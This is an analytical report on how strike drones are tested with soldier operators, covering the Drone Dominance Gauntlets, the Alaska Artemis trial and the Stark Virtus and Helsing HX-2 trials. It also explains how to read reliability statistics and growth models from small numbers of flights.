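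The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded trust during the flights. The participants estimated it afterwards, partly from body language and how often the pilot had disengaged the software. The trust curves therefore aren't independent evidence that low trust caused the takeovers. The study also had only five participants, and five of the paper's seven authors worked for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues discuss flights in normal operations, without jamming.

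The taxiing result is still useful to drone testers. A takeover may mean that the software failed, that the soldier wrongly thought it had, or that she was tired of waiting. The quickest way to find out is to ask her straight after landing. Video of hand positions could also help, since it shows when an operator is getting ready to intervene, even if she never does.

### Two hours or four days of training

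In Gauntlet I, operators received two hours of training on each drone. Metz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this was a proxy for whether ordinary soldiers and Marines could use the drones, but he added that the operators were experienced, though most of the drones were new to them. The test therefore measured how quickly a skilled pilot can switch to another drone, which is easier than learning to fly drones for the first time.

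Operators were due to get much more training time for Gauntlet II. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reported a plan for four days, while the rules that S2MARTS published in April 2026 specified about three. After the qualifying round, Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* reported that operators would have a week. The programme promised more training time, among other changes, after hearing from companies, and a company whose drone is hard to learn has an obvious reason to ask for it.

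The amount of training operators receive can change which drone performs better. Suppose testers train separate groups of similar soldiers for either two hours or four days on each of two drones and get these results.

| | After two hours | After four days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple drone | 12 of 20 missions | 13 of 20 missions |
| Drone with more functions | 8 of 20 missions | 17 of 20 missions |

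A two-hour trial would favour a simpler drone than a four-day trial would. Inside Unmanned Systems expected the longer training to shift the emphasis from ease of use towards more capable drones that need some skill. Both results could be right for different users. The publication suggested that simple drones might suit regular infantry, and more capable ones dedicated strike units.

Trials should ideally give soldiers as much training as their army will give them. Winners of Gauntlet II have to send specialists to six sites in the United States for about a week each, to train about 20 students at a time, so the first users will get something close to the longer training. Soldiers who join those units later may have only the manual and a colleague's advice, so a two-hour test is also useful. Neither test covers what soldiers remember after a month without flying. Testers could check this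 by inviting some of them back.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that drones reached longer distances in Gauntlet II than in Gauntlet I. We can't tell how much of this came from training, because the drones and the terrain also changed. Having a few crews fly Gauntlet II after only two hours' training would have helped to show how much training mattered.

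### What can the operator still control after the link fails?

Metz told senators that operators are always "on the loop". But the Gauntlet II rules list continuing a mission after losing the command link as a possible advantage. While the link is down, an operator's only control comes from what she approved earlier and the default her crew set before launch.

A trial can test this directly, with inert payloads and dummy targets. Jamming can block commands and video separately, so there are four cases to fly: neither blocked, only commands blocked, only video blocked, and both blocked.

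| What still works | What the operator sees | What she can do | What to find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands and video | Live picture | Approve or abort | The last moment at which an abort still works |
| Video only | Live picture of an aircraft that ignores her | Nothing | How soon she realises that her commands aren't arriving |
| Commands only | Frozen or blank picture | Approve or abort without seeing | Whether the software accepts an approval based on an old picture |
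| Neither | Last picture received | Nothing | Whether the aircraft does what she expected |

An abort can come too late even when the link is perfect. Suppose the drone approaches at 25 metres per second, and the soldier takes four seconds to notice a person beside the target and press the button. The drone covers 100 metres in that time and needs 50 more to turn away, so she can't save anyone who steps into view when it is less than 150 metres away. Testers can measure this distance by placing a mannequin near the target on some flights without telling her.

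How the drone should respond to a failure depends as much on when it happens as on what kind it is. If the link fails before the operator has chosen a target, the drone could circle, return or land. If it fails after she has chosen a truck but before the final approach, the drone might continue, though by then the truck may have moved or people may have gathered around it. A time limit on her approval would reduce this risk, but it would also stop some missions that would have succeeded. During the final approach, turning away may be dangerous if the drone comes down somewhere nobody has checked.

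According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the programme required munitions to have a way to end the mission or make themselves permanently inert. A trial should check that the warhead's default is compatible with the drone's, because a drone that returns home after losing its link shouldn't arrive with a live warhead.

Before each flight, testers can easily ask the operator what the drone will do if the link fails, then compare her answer with what happens. If she expects it to return and it continues to the target, the trial has failed, however accurately the drone flies. This comparison doesn't settle whether the arrangement meets the legal duties on human judgment, but it would be hard to argue that she exercised judgment over behavior she had misunderstood.

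### Hand-picked crews and helpful engineers

Trials with real soldiers can still make a drone look better than it is. Owen West, then the programme's senior adviser, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the organisers of the first Gauntlet had "collected the best operators from across the joint force". Skilled pilots can show what a drone can do at its best, but they can also compensate for a poor interface. Zoldi reports that Metz planned to include less experienced flyers in Gauntlet II. Drawing crews by lot from the units that will receive the drone is even better.

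Company engineers can distort test results just by being available to help. Metz praised firms at Fort Benning for modifying their drones on the spot, which helped soldiers hit targets 10 kilometres away. This is excellent in a developmental test, but the hits depended partly on engineers who won't be there in combat. Testers can withdraw company help in steps, first allowing advice only by radio and then none, and count every flight with outside help separately. S2MARTS warned companies not to expect contact with operators during Gauntlet II's scenarios. In Project G.I., another Pentagon competition, companies were to train military operators several days in advance, and NSIN, the innovation office involved, wanted service members to do the flying wherever possible.

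The Drone Dominance programme could also measure how much a drone depends on its maker's pilots. Company pilots flew in the qualifying round for Gauntlet II, and service members flew in the Gauntlet itself. The later competition for reusable bomber drones is arranged the same way, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*. If service members repeated a qualifying task under the same conditions, the difference in success rates would show how much the company's pilots had contributed.

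Learning between flights is harder to avoid. Suppose two equally good drones each succeed on 60 percent of crews' first attempts at a route and 70 percent of their second attempts. If every crew flies drone A first, drone B will appear 10 percentage points better. If half the crews start with B, both drones average 65 percent. Changing the route and when jamming starts also helps, because crews can't then rely on remembering where the jamming began.

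Crews also learn from each other. In the U.S. Army's *Soldiers compete for best drone warfighter title*, an officer at a drone competition said that operators from every unit were sharing lessons on the practice range. Sharing lessons helps the units, but in a trial it would give later crews an advantage over earlier ones.

Operators' eagerness to please is the hardest distortion to measure. West said the pilots were as "obsessed" as he was with improving American drones. Such people may rate a promising prototype generously, especially if the engineer who stayed up all night repairing it is standing next to them. Collecting private written ratings before anyone discusses the flight should reduce this pressure. Soldiers can easily say yes to "Would you take this drone to battle?", so it also helps to ask whether they would carry it instead of their current drone, or instead of extra ammunition,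 which makes them consider what they would give up.

Fresh crews are particularly valuable for testing a repair. A soldier who lost the drone to spoofing on Monday will watch the terrain closely on Tuesday and may correct the course before the new software has to, so the repair can appear to work without having been tested. A crew that never saw the original failure gives the software a fairer test, so the organisers need to keep some trained soldiers away from the early flights.

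## What have trials with operators found so far?

Since June 2025, soldiers have taken part in three notable sets of trials of strike drones: four days in Alaska, the two Gauntlets of the Drone Dominance Program, and a series of British and German trials that included the Virtus, a drone made by the German startup Stark. In all three, the later results were better than the earlier ones. Soldiers will get better drones if the results improved because engineers repaired the drones, but results can also improve without any change to the drones, through practice, easier conditions, or the elimination of the weakest companies.

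### Alaska, June 2025

The Defense Innovation Unit held the Alaska trial near Fort Wainwright for Project Artemis. *AV's Cutting-Edge One-Way Attack UAS Secures DIU Backing Under Project Artemis* (2025), a press release from the contractor AeroVironment, describes the project as a way to quickly test long-range, one-way drones. According to Defense News, officials wanted to see whether the drones could find, track and hit a target while soldiers disrupted their navigation and communications.

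Of the four companies with Artemis contracts, AeroVironment and Dragoon flew in Alaska, and two Ukrainian firms tested at home. AeroVironment's drone, which takes off from a rail and navigates without satellites, carried experimental software written for the project. Dragoon's drone, the Sender, takes off vertically. Defense News reported that five companies in all brought drones or radios to the Alaska range, and that most of them had never flown their equipment outside a laboratory.

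On the first day the companies made baseline flights while soldiers of the 11th Airborne Division tried out their jammers, which had less effect than the organisers had hoped. Much of the jamming equipment was more than 20 years old. The Army had used it in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it was poorly suited to jamming the drones' command links. By the end of the second day the testers had switched to jamming satellite navigation. Old jammers are more useful for this because satellite signals are weak and stay on the same frequencies.

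On the second day, AeroVironment's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and eventually crashed into a hill. Dragoon's drone flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Trent Emeneker, the official in charge, said that jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways and that he couldn't judge the cause without analysing the data.

His caution seems right. AeroVironment's drone did not depend on satellites, so satellite jamming alone should not have made it miss the target. The jamming may have blocked the link to the operator, or some part of the software may still have used satellite positions. Or the fault may have had nothing to do with jamming. Repeating the flight with the jammers off would have tested that, but Defense News does not report whether anyone tried it.

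By the end of the trial, both drones had made impacts and were getting closer to their targets. The same two companies flew throughout, so the improvement can't have come from weaker companies dropping out. Overnight repairs are the most likely explanation, and officials had wanted to see whether companies could return the next day with a better solution. However, Defense News gives no miss distances and does not describe the repairs, and other things changed during the trial. The crews got more practice on the range. The soldiers made the test easier by concentrating less on the command link, but they also made it harder by getting better at choosing the right jammer.

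A simple check would have been to reload the second day's software onto a drone on the fourth day and fly the old and new versions over the same route against the same jamming.

The soldiers mainly acted as opponents. Neither of the two reports from the range describes soldiers flying the drones, so the trial provides little evidence of how well soldiers can use them. It provides no evidence about severe cold or darkness because it took place in late June, with nearly 21 hours of daylight.

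Emeneker said that one of the two Ukrainian firms in Artemis had already met its contract's testing requirements in Ukraine. The other was rebuilding after a Russian attack destroyed its production facilities. Defense News does not report what jamming or weather the first firm's drone faced, so its success doesn't show that it was better than the two drones in Alaska.

### Gauntlet I, February and March 2026

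The first Gauntlet was much larger, and service members flew the drones. Twenty-six companies each brought one type of drone to Fort Benning, where about 100 soldiers, Marines and special operations troops tested them over two weeks. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the troops first had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, with a single drone and then with several at once. They then searched for targets within about 5 kilometres in an urban area, where buildings can interrupt the command link. The organisers explicitly left out tests of night flying and of resistance to jamming and other counter-drone measures.

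Only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometres, according to a later Defense Innovation Unit post quoted by Harper. Nobody was jamming them. Poor interfaces and only two hours of training probably contributed to the low rate.

The winner was a version of the Shrike, a drone made by the British company Skycutter and Ukraine's Skyfall. Its pilot controls it through 20 kilometres of optical fibre. The fibre keeps the video clear when trees or hills would block a radio signal, which may have helped the Shrike at Fort Benning. Its immunity to jamming can't have given the drone the lead, because the trial had no jamming.

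The leaderboard combined mission performance with soldiers' ratings and an assessment of each company's readiness for production. General Cherry and Vector Defense did well in the missions but did not make the overall list of 11 winners.

### Gauntlet II, August and September 2026

The second Gauntlet began with a qualifying round at Camp Grayling in June. sUAS News' *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage* (2026) reports that 49 manufacturers took part and 19 advanced. The winners then had to deliver 120 drones of each type, and the organisers encouraged them to keep improving their designs.

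The main trials took place at Fort Carson in Colorado from August 24 to September 2, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian EW System From Unwave Participated in Drone Dominance Tests in USA* (2026). Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, an average of about 81 per type. Eleven types competed at long distance, and all reached 15 kilometres. The other 12 competed in close quarters, a category designed for buildings, trenches and tunnels.

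S2MARTS had asked for drones that could fly in rain, wind and heat, by day and by night, and under jamming of both radio links and satellite navigation, but the drones may not have faced all of these conditions. Perennial Autonomy, the winner at long distance, said operators flew its drones on day and night missions (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). Neither Terrill nor Harper reports any wind speed, rainfall or temperature, so Gauntlet II can't be counted as a test of bad weather. Its dates also rule out the kind of cold soldiers met in Alaska in February.

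Thin air certainly made flying harder at Fort Carson than at Fort Benning. Fort Carson is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is roughly 16 percent thinner than at the coast. A drone there needs about 9 percent more power to hover, by the formula in the section on weather.

### What Phantom Defense did to the drones

There is better evidence about the jamming, mostly from the companies that supplied the equipment. *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian maker of electronic warfare equipment, built the counter-drone environment for Gauntlet II. The company brought several kinds of jammer, a system that intercepts drones' video, and software that detects drones and coordinates the response.

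*Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Systems from Phantom Defense Tested in USA* (Safronov, 2026) reports that, according to the company, jamming affected every radio-controlled drone in the relevant part of the tests. In some cases it disrupted the control channel, and in others the video or another part of the radio link.

"Affected" could mean anything from a second of broken video to a lost drone, and the results for individual manufacturers are secret. Phantom Defense also sells jammers, so it has a reason to emphasise the effect of jamming. Perennial has the opposite incentive, and said its drones proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions". Both accounts could be true, because a drone whose software is already following a target may still hit it after the video fails. Neros, which won the close-quarters category, advertises this ability in its Archer AI drone, which it says can fly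 itself to a target the operator has selected.

Unwave, a second Ukrainian company, brought four jammers. Militarnyi gives effective ranges for three of them, from 50 to a little over 300 metres. A drone could therefore fly almost the whole 15 kilometres before jammers of this kind had much effect. At 25 metres per second, it would cross the last 300 metres in 12 seconds and the last 50 in two. Phantom Defense's largest system, meant to protect headquarters and strongpoints, may well reach further, but Safronov does not give its range.

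Reaching 15 kilometres is therefore weak evidence of resistance to jamming. The number of drones that hit their targets after entering a jammer's range would be more useful, but the results Harper quotes do not include a hit rate.

The drones may not all have faced the same jamming either. Before the event, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* predicted continuous jamming. But Phantom Defense's claim covers only the drones admitted to one phase of testing, and Unwave counted 14 drone manufacturers at the trials rather than 19, perhaps because it saw only part of the event. A company whose drone flew mostly on days without jamming would have had an advantage, and outsiders can't check whether the organisers corrected for this.

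It is also unclear whether the drones lost satellite navigation. The rules called for it, but neither Ukrainian company is reported to have mentioned satellite signals being jammed or spoofed at Fort Carson. Leo Burkardt, an Army officer who presented the test plans to industry, had acknowledged that limits on radio emissions make realistic jamming difficult on American ranges, Inside Unmanned Systems reported. Phantom Defense later said that the frequency restrictions were strict and that conditions differed from combat in Ukraine.

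Even so, the threats in Gauntlet II were much more realistic than those in the Alaska trial, because the opponents came from a country at war and brought current equipment. The choice of jammer can decide the result. At Baltic Trust 26, a NATO exercise in Latvia, Unwave's system was the only one able to jam a drone, according to Militarnyi. A drone tested there against any of the other systems would have seemed highly resistant to jamming.

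### Why the second Gauntlet went better

The results went from 24 percent of drones at 10 kilometres to every type at 15 kilometres in about six months. The drones probably improved, but much less can be known about the improvement than a reader might conclude from these two figures.

The 24 percent may refer to individual aircraft or to types of drone. The second figure refers to types, and a type may have needed to reach 15 kilometres only once to count. Suppose a type of drone reaches the required distance on 24 percent of its flights. In 20 attempts, its chance of getting there at least once is

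1 − 0.76²⁰ ≈ 99.6 percent.

The chance that 11 such types would all get there at least once is 0.996¹¹, or about 96 percent. So drones that failed on three flights out of four could have produced the second Gauntlet's result. The real drones were probably much more reliable, but the published figures can't show that.

The furthest target in Gauntlet I was 10 kilometres away, so that trial did not test whether drones could fly 15. The 15 kilometres are therefore not proof of greater reach either.

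Selection is an even bigger problem for the comparison. S2MARTS's rules required every long-range drone to fly at least 10 kilometres in the qualifying round, and the organisers could dismiss any that did not. If they had done so before Gauntlet I, only drones capable of 10 kilometres would have remained, and the success rate at that distance could have been close to 100 percent even if no drone had been repaired.

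A comparison of Inside Unmanned Systems' list of entrants with Harper's list of participants suggests that 14 of the 19 companies that qualified for Fort Carson had flown in Gauntlet I, three of them apparently under a different name. Eight of the 11 long-distance drones came from these returning companies, so the better results did not come mainly from newcomers. Companies had registered 78 types of drone for the qualifying round, but only 23 flew in the Gauntlet itself, so the results come from a small and carefully chosen group.

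Several other conditions changed between the two events, some making the long-distance task easier and some making it harder.

| Condition | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II | Likely effect on long-distance results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the drone | One drone for both long-range and urban missions | Companies could enter a drone for long range only | Better |
| Supporting equipment | Not specified in the published reports | Relay drones allowed as part of the system | Better |
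| Operator training | Two hours | Several days | Better |
| Radio jamming | None | Control and video links, for at least part of the event | Worse |
| Time of day | No night test | Day and night | Worse |
| Altitude of the site | Near sea level | About 1,800 metres | Worse |
| Batteries and motors | Looser rules on where they came from | No Chinese batteries or motors | Worse, if the replacements perform less well |

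The first row may matter a great deal. A drone that must fly through a window has to be small, which limits its battery. Once companies could enter a separate drone for long range, they could make that drone bigger, with a larger battery, without any improvement in engineering skill. Relay drones could also have extended the command link, which might otherwise have failed before the battery ran out.

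Companies made changes after Gauntlet I. Performance Drone Works told Inside Unmanned Systems that feedback from operators had taught it to guide users through the whole mission, from pairing the drone with its controller to the final approach, with a countdown of the distance to the target. It had also worked to adapt jam-resistant communications from its larger drone. These changes sound sensible, but the company was not among the 19 at Fort Carson, so Gauntlet II produced no evidence about whether they helped soldiers. Like Performance Drone Works, AeroVironment, whose drone crashed in Alaska, was on the list of entrants but did not reach Fort Carson.

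The best public evidence that repairs improve a drone's performance comes from Neros. Its Archer came second among 26 drones in Gauntlet I. An AI version with terminal guidance then came first of 12 in close quarters and third of 11 at long distance, this time under jamming. Even this evidence is indirect, since a company can rise in a ranking because its rivals did worse.

Skycutter did worse in Gauntlet II, coming fourth at long distance and not placing in close quarters. After Gauntlet I, Inside Unmanned Systems had suggested that adding electronic warfare might strengthen the position of fibre-optic drones such as Skycutter's Shrike. Skycutter's result could mean that radio-controlled drones with good autonomy have caught up, but it could also reflect price, supply chains, or the company entering a different drone. It is hard to tell because the programme published its scoring method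 for Gauntlet I but stated in the rules for Gauntlet II that it would not share one (DroneXL, 2026).

The organisers could have measured the effect of repairs directly by keeping some drones from Gauntlet I. The same operators could then have flown ten old Archers and ten new ones at Fort Carson, in random order and against the same jamming. If six old drones and nine new ones had hit their targets, the difference could not have come from selection, training or the weather. A couple of days of flying would have been enough to test several companies' drones this way.

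The third Gauntlet should offer better opportunities for such comparisons. S2MARTS describes plans for a semi-permanent test site, possibly with GPS jamming, where companies could adapt their drones in weeks instead of months. A company that can return to the same site and jammer can fly the old and new versions of its drone side by side.

### Virtus in Kenya and Germany, October to December 2025

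In October 2025 the British Army tested drones during Haraka Storm, an annual exercise in Kenya. The companies invited included Anduril, Helsing and Stark. Crews faced 35 °C heat, torrential rain that flooded roads, and flying termites.

Stark launched two of the four Virtus drones it brought to Haraka Storm, and both missed their targets, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people. One person said the drones had missed "considerably". One drone's battery also caught fire.

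Resilience Media heard that the battery burst into flames in the air, but the Financial Times reported that it caught fire on impact, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. A fire in the air could have caused the miss, and heat could have contributed to it. A fire on impact would be a result of the crash, so the engineers would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the miss. A log of the battery's temperature and voltage would probably show when the fire started.

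Stark's Virtus drone also missed in a German trial near Munster in the same month. Across the British and German trials, it missed on all four strike attempts, DroneXL wrote, citing the Financial Times. Helsing's competing drone, the HX-2, reportedly hit its targets repeatedly.

Stark replied that both trials were experimental and that it had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya. This seems to contradict Resilience Media's account of two launches. Both could be right if Stark was counting flights that did not end in a strike, but "successful" would then describe an easier task than the one the army cared about.

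In December the German armed forces evaluated both drones at the Altmark training centre. DroneXL reported that Carsten Breuer, Germany's highest-ranking soldier, cited hit probabilities above 90 percent for each. If Virtus had been hitting 90 percent of its targets in October, the chance of four misses in a row would have been one in 10,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and either the drone or the test must have changed between October and December.

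Two months is long enough to fix software, and Stark said at the time that it was adapting the British and German versions. The version used in Ukraine relied on a separate reconnaissance drone to find the target. If the newer versions had to do more of the searching themselves, they may have been less mature in October, which would make rapid improvement plausible.

The test may also have become easier. Kenya's heat can't be the whole reason for the October failures, because Virtus also missed in Germany. But hit rates depend on more than temperature. DroneXL does not report the number of attempts in December, the distance, the wind, who was flying, whether anyone jammed the drones, or whether the targets moved. An experienced crew attacking a parked vehicle at a known position would have a much easier job than soldiers searching for one under jamming.

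The HX-2 flew in both months, so its results could help separate these explanations. If it had also hit 90 percent of its targets in October, the test would probably have been about equally hard both times, and Virtus's improvement would point to repairs. If the HX-2's rate had risen from 50 to 90 percent, an easier test would become a more likely explanation for part of Virtus's rise too. Reports that the HX-2 hit "repeatedly" in October are too vague for this comparison. Publishing the number of attempts and hits for both drones would take the German army little effort and make the December result far more informative.

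### Is early failure useful?

After the October trials, people in the drone industry argued that failures like Stark's are a normal and even necessary part of development. An official at Britain's Ministry of Defence told Resilience Media that a company without failures is probably not pushing hard enough, and that it was refreshing to see real tests instead of hard-to-verify claims of success. Others pointed out that established arms companies have similar failures, but often out of public view at their own test sites.

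Helsing's first strike drone, the HF-1, had problems in Ukraine before the company developed the HX-2. Quantum Systems' Vector reconnaissance drone was vulnerable to electronic warfare when it first arrived there. Resilience Media reports that Quantum Systems publicly acknowledged the problems, fixed them, and became one of the more successful foreign suppliers in Ukraine.

These examples are less convincing than they look because people chose them after the companies had recovered. A startup that failed in its first trial and never fixed its drone wouldn't be on the list. Many of the people making the argument also build drones or invest in them. Even Stark's competitors defended it, and Resilience Media suggests they did so because one company's failure can damage confidence in the whole young market.

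Nicholas Nelson, a partner at the investment firm Archangel, disagreed. He said that the defence sector should be much less forgiving of companies that underperform, and that promising more than a product can do is dangerous. Ukrainian soldiers at the front may have to choose between a drone that they know works about 80 percent of the time and a new one that might work better, and people can die if they pick the new one and it fails.

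This is a good reason to want failures to happen on a test range, where the loss is an airframe. But a company learns little from losing a drone unless it finds the cause.

One source told Resilience Media that the drone part of Haraka Storm was partly meant to persuade British Army leaders to rely more on drones of this kind. The two misses looked like a disaster to people who expected a demonstration of a finished product, but Stark was treating the event as an experiment, and the engineers saw the misses as ordinary development. Telling the audience beforehand which drones were prototypes would have avoided some of the argument.

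John Ridge of the NATO Innovation Fund, which has invested in Stark, proposed judging a company by whether it can learn from its failures and build a better version, which is a fair standard. The December hit rate suggests that Stark may have met it. Stronger evidence would come from diagnosing each of the four October misses, then flying the repaired drone on the same tasks, with some flights in the heat and rain of Kenya.

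## How much do a few dozen flights prove?

One failed flight with a good log can prove that a drone has a weakness. In the imagined trial, an afternoon flight showed that the software kept using bad positions for forty seconds, and later successes with the same software could not have disproved this. Successful flights can only limit how often a weakness could be causing failures, so they can't prove that it is absent.

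A crash proves much less without a log. AeroVironment's crash in Alaska (Defense News, 2025) showed that the drone could fail in those conditions, but not why. Even with a good log, a single crash is weak evidence of how often the drone fails, because one failure in one flight is compatible with almost any failure rate above 5 percent.

### Flights without a failure

If a drone has a chance f of failing on any one flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A drone that fails on 20 percent of flights has only about a 1 percent chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure, so 20 clean flights are strong evidence against a failure rate that high. They don't rule out a failure rate of 10 percent, because a drone with that rate would still have a 12 percent chance of completing all 20.

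By convention, testers rule out every failure rate that would have produced the result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, or f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Twenty flights without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This confidence level means that testers who always calculate the limit this way will set it below the true failure rate in at most 5 percent of trials.

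| Flights, all clean | Highest failure rate still allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The last row comes from the documentation for `reliability`, a software package for engineers. It is relevant to systems like flight termination, which should almost never fail and which engineers can test thousands of times on a bench.

A reliability claim needs to include its confidence level. JPL, a NASA laboratory, points out in a technical report that testers can express one result as any number of combinations of reliability and confidence. Five clean flights support "at least 55 percent reliable" at 95 percent confidence and "at least 87 percent reliable" at 50 percent confidence. A seller would probably prefer to quote the second. Conventions for calculating these figures also differ. At 95 percent confidence, *Physical AI* (2026),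 a survey of robotics research, gives 83.2 percent as the lowest success rate compatible with 20 successes in 20 trials, whereas the table implies 86 percent. The survey splits the 5 percent chance of error between overestimating and underestimating reliability, while the table allows only for overestimating it.

Supporting a claim of 95 percent reliability takes 59 clean flights, meaning flights without a failure. If each of the 24 combinations of interference, weather and light in the earlier plan must meet that standard separately, the team needs 24 × 59 = 1,416 clean flights. Gauntlet II, a huge trial by the standards of this field, averaged about 81 sorties per type of drone. Spread evenly over 24 combinations, 81 sorties would give about three flights each, and three clean flights are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

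A test that permits no failures will also reject many good drones. A drone that succeeds on 99 percent of flights in every combination has a 55 percent chance of completing 59 flights without a failure, and less than one chance in a million of completing all 1,416 without one. Permitting one failure per combination makes the test fairer, but raises the number of flights in each from 59 to 93.

Most teams will instead fly a mixture of conditions and calculate one overall rate. This is reasonable if they remember that the average can hide a combination in which the drone always fails. Suppose a drone fails every time satellite jamming, low cloud and darkness occur together, but never in the other 23 combinations. If the team flies all 24 equally often, the overall failure rate is 4.2 percent, and the drone meets a 95 percent standard. Testers should therefore choose a few combinations they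 expect to be the worst and fly those many times.

More time on test ranges would help. Chris Bonzagni, a consultant who helps American drone companies test in Ukraine, told C4ISRNET (2025) that Ukrainian firms have access to ranges and "just do reps and reps and reps and reps."

### What the reported hit counts allow

When a trial includes both hits and misses, the same reasoning gives a lower and an upper limit on the hit rate. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a trial would produce at least the observed number of hits only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, a trial would produce that number or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this an exact interval because it needs no approximation for small samples.

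Four published hit counts for strike drones are suitable for this question. Virtus had no hits in four attempts in October 2025, according to DroneXL (2025). Helsing's HX-2 reportedly hit 17 times in 17 launches at Munster that month, according to United24 Media. It hit in 15 of 17 engagements during an exercise in Lithuania, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026), and in 5 of 14 cases in Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*.

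| Drone and place | Hits | Compatible hit rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtus, Kenya and Germany | 0 of 4 | 0 to 53% |
| HX-2, Ukraine | 5 of 14 | 13 to 65% |
| HX-2, Lithuania | 15 of 17 | 64 to 99% |
| HX-2, Munster | 17 of 17 | 84 to 100% |

The first and last rows use the one-sided limit, since a rate can't fall below zero or rise above 100 percent.

Virtus's misses in October rule out a hit rate of 90 percent, but not one of 50 percent. The count from Ukraine fits either a poor weapon or a fairly good one. The difference between the HX-2's results in Ukraine and Lithuania probably isn't luck, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. If the drone had the same hit rate in both places, Ukraine would come out this much worse only about once in 300 pairs of trials. The counts can't show what caused the difference.

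The count from Munster is also weak evidence that repairs, rather than an easier test, explain Virtus's improvement. If the HX-2 was already hitting nearly everything in October, the rate above 90 percent that DroneXL (2026) reports for it in December gives no sign that the test became easier. The evidence is weak because a drone that hits 17 of 17 can't do better on an easier test.

Small improvements are even harder to detect than low failure rates. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials of each version, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points overnight would be good progress for a company, but a week of testing on a range will probably not detect it.

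### Reliability growth

These calculations assume the drone stays the same. In a sandbox trial the engineers keep repairing it, so an average over all flights includes failures they have already fixed. Reliability growth models are meant to estimate how often the drone fails now.

The best-known model goes back to J. T. Duane, who noticed in the 1960s that aircraft equipment under development followed a regular pattern. When he plotted the total number of failures against the total test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. This corresponds to

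N(t) = λt^β,

where N(t) is the expected number of failures after t flights or hours, λ sets the overall level, and β describes the trend. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant. Below 1 the drone is improving, and above 1 it is getting worse. Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook, sets out the method, and the statistics program JMP still offers it, according to its manual, JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026).

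Suppose a drone has failed 10 times after 20 flights and 14 times after 40. Doubling the flights multiplied the failures by 1.4, so

β = ln(14/10) / ln(40/20) ≈ 0.49.

The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), which is the same as β times the average rate:

0.49 × 14/40 ≈ 0.17 per flight.

The average rate is 14/40 = 0.35, about twice as high. The last 20 flights had a failure rate of 4/20 = 0.20. The model gives a lower figure because it assumes the drone was still improving during those flights.

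This example is only an illustration. A curve with two adjustable numbers will pass exactly through any two points, so the fit doesn't test whether the model is right. The handbook requires at least three intervals of data, with failures in at least two of them. Luck could also have produced some of the trend. If a drone never improved and had 14 failures in 40 flights, there would be about a 5 percent chance of four or fewer falling in the second half. Even much larger data sets leave a lot of uncertainty. In one of the handbook's own examples, with 45 failures in 300 hours, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average time between failures at the end runs from 5.7 to 11.9 hours.

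Repairs also tend to be less complete than engineers hope. The handbook reports that the average repair in past programmes cut a fault's failure rate by about 70 percent. A fault that ruined 20 percent of flights before such a repair would still ruin 6 percent afterwards. The chance of five clean repeat flights would then be 73 percent, so five clean flights can't show that the fault has gone.

### When the growth model breaks

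The model assumes that repairs are the only change from one test to the next. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel's review of Pentagon practice, gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold, then test in the heat. The system may fail more often in the heat even though it has fewer faults. The panel writes that reliability growth is "specific to the conditions of use".

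DARPA's trials of drones flying without GPS show how badly this can mislead. The drones failed to reach the goal in 49 of the first 120 runs, and in 562 of all 812 runs by the end of the fourth experiment, by Norton and Yanco's counts. Because the courses were getting harder, the curve through those two points has a β of about 1.28, which would normally mean that the drones were getting worse. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a company moves from heavy to light jamming during the week, its drones will seem to improve greatly.

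New software can also invalidate the model. The panel notes that adding functions can lower reliability when faults in the new functions outweigh repairs to the old ones. Retraining an autonomous drone's image recognition may change its behaviour in every scene, including those it used to handle well. *Physical AI* counts even a change in how often the software issues commands as a change to the system under test. Large repairs cause a milder version of the same problem, because the model's smooth curve can't follow a sudden jump. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing* (2013) advises against using the curve to assess the latest version when differences between versions make it fit poorly.

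A sensible rule is to start a new count with every major release and to test every release under the same few conditions. The growth curve is then useful for minor repairs between releases, but it is a poor tool for forecasting. The panel doesn't support using such models for predictions without thorough validation, and expects that validation would usually show they can't predict beyond the very near future.

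### When 20 flights count as four

The intervals above treat each flight as independent. But flights on one day share the weather, the crew, the batteries and usually the jammer. If that jammer uses frequencies the drone handles well, the drone will have that advantage on every flight that day. In Alaska, a single Army division supplied the jamming for the whole four-day event.

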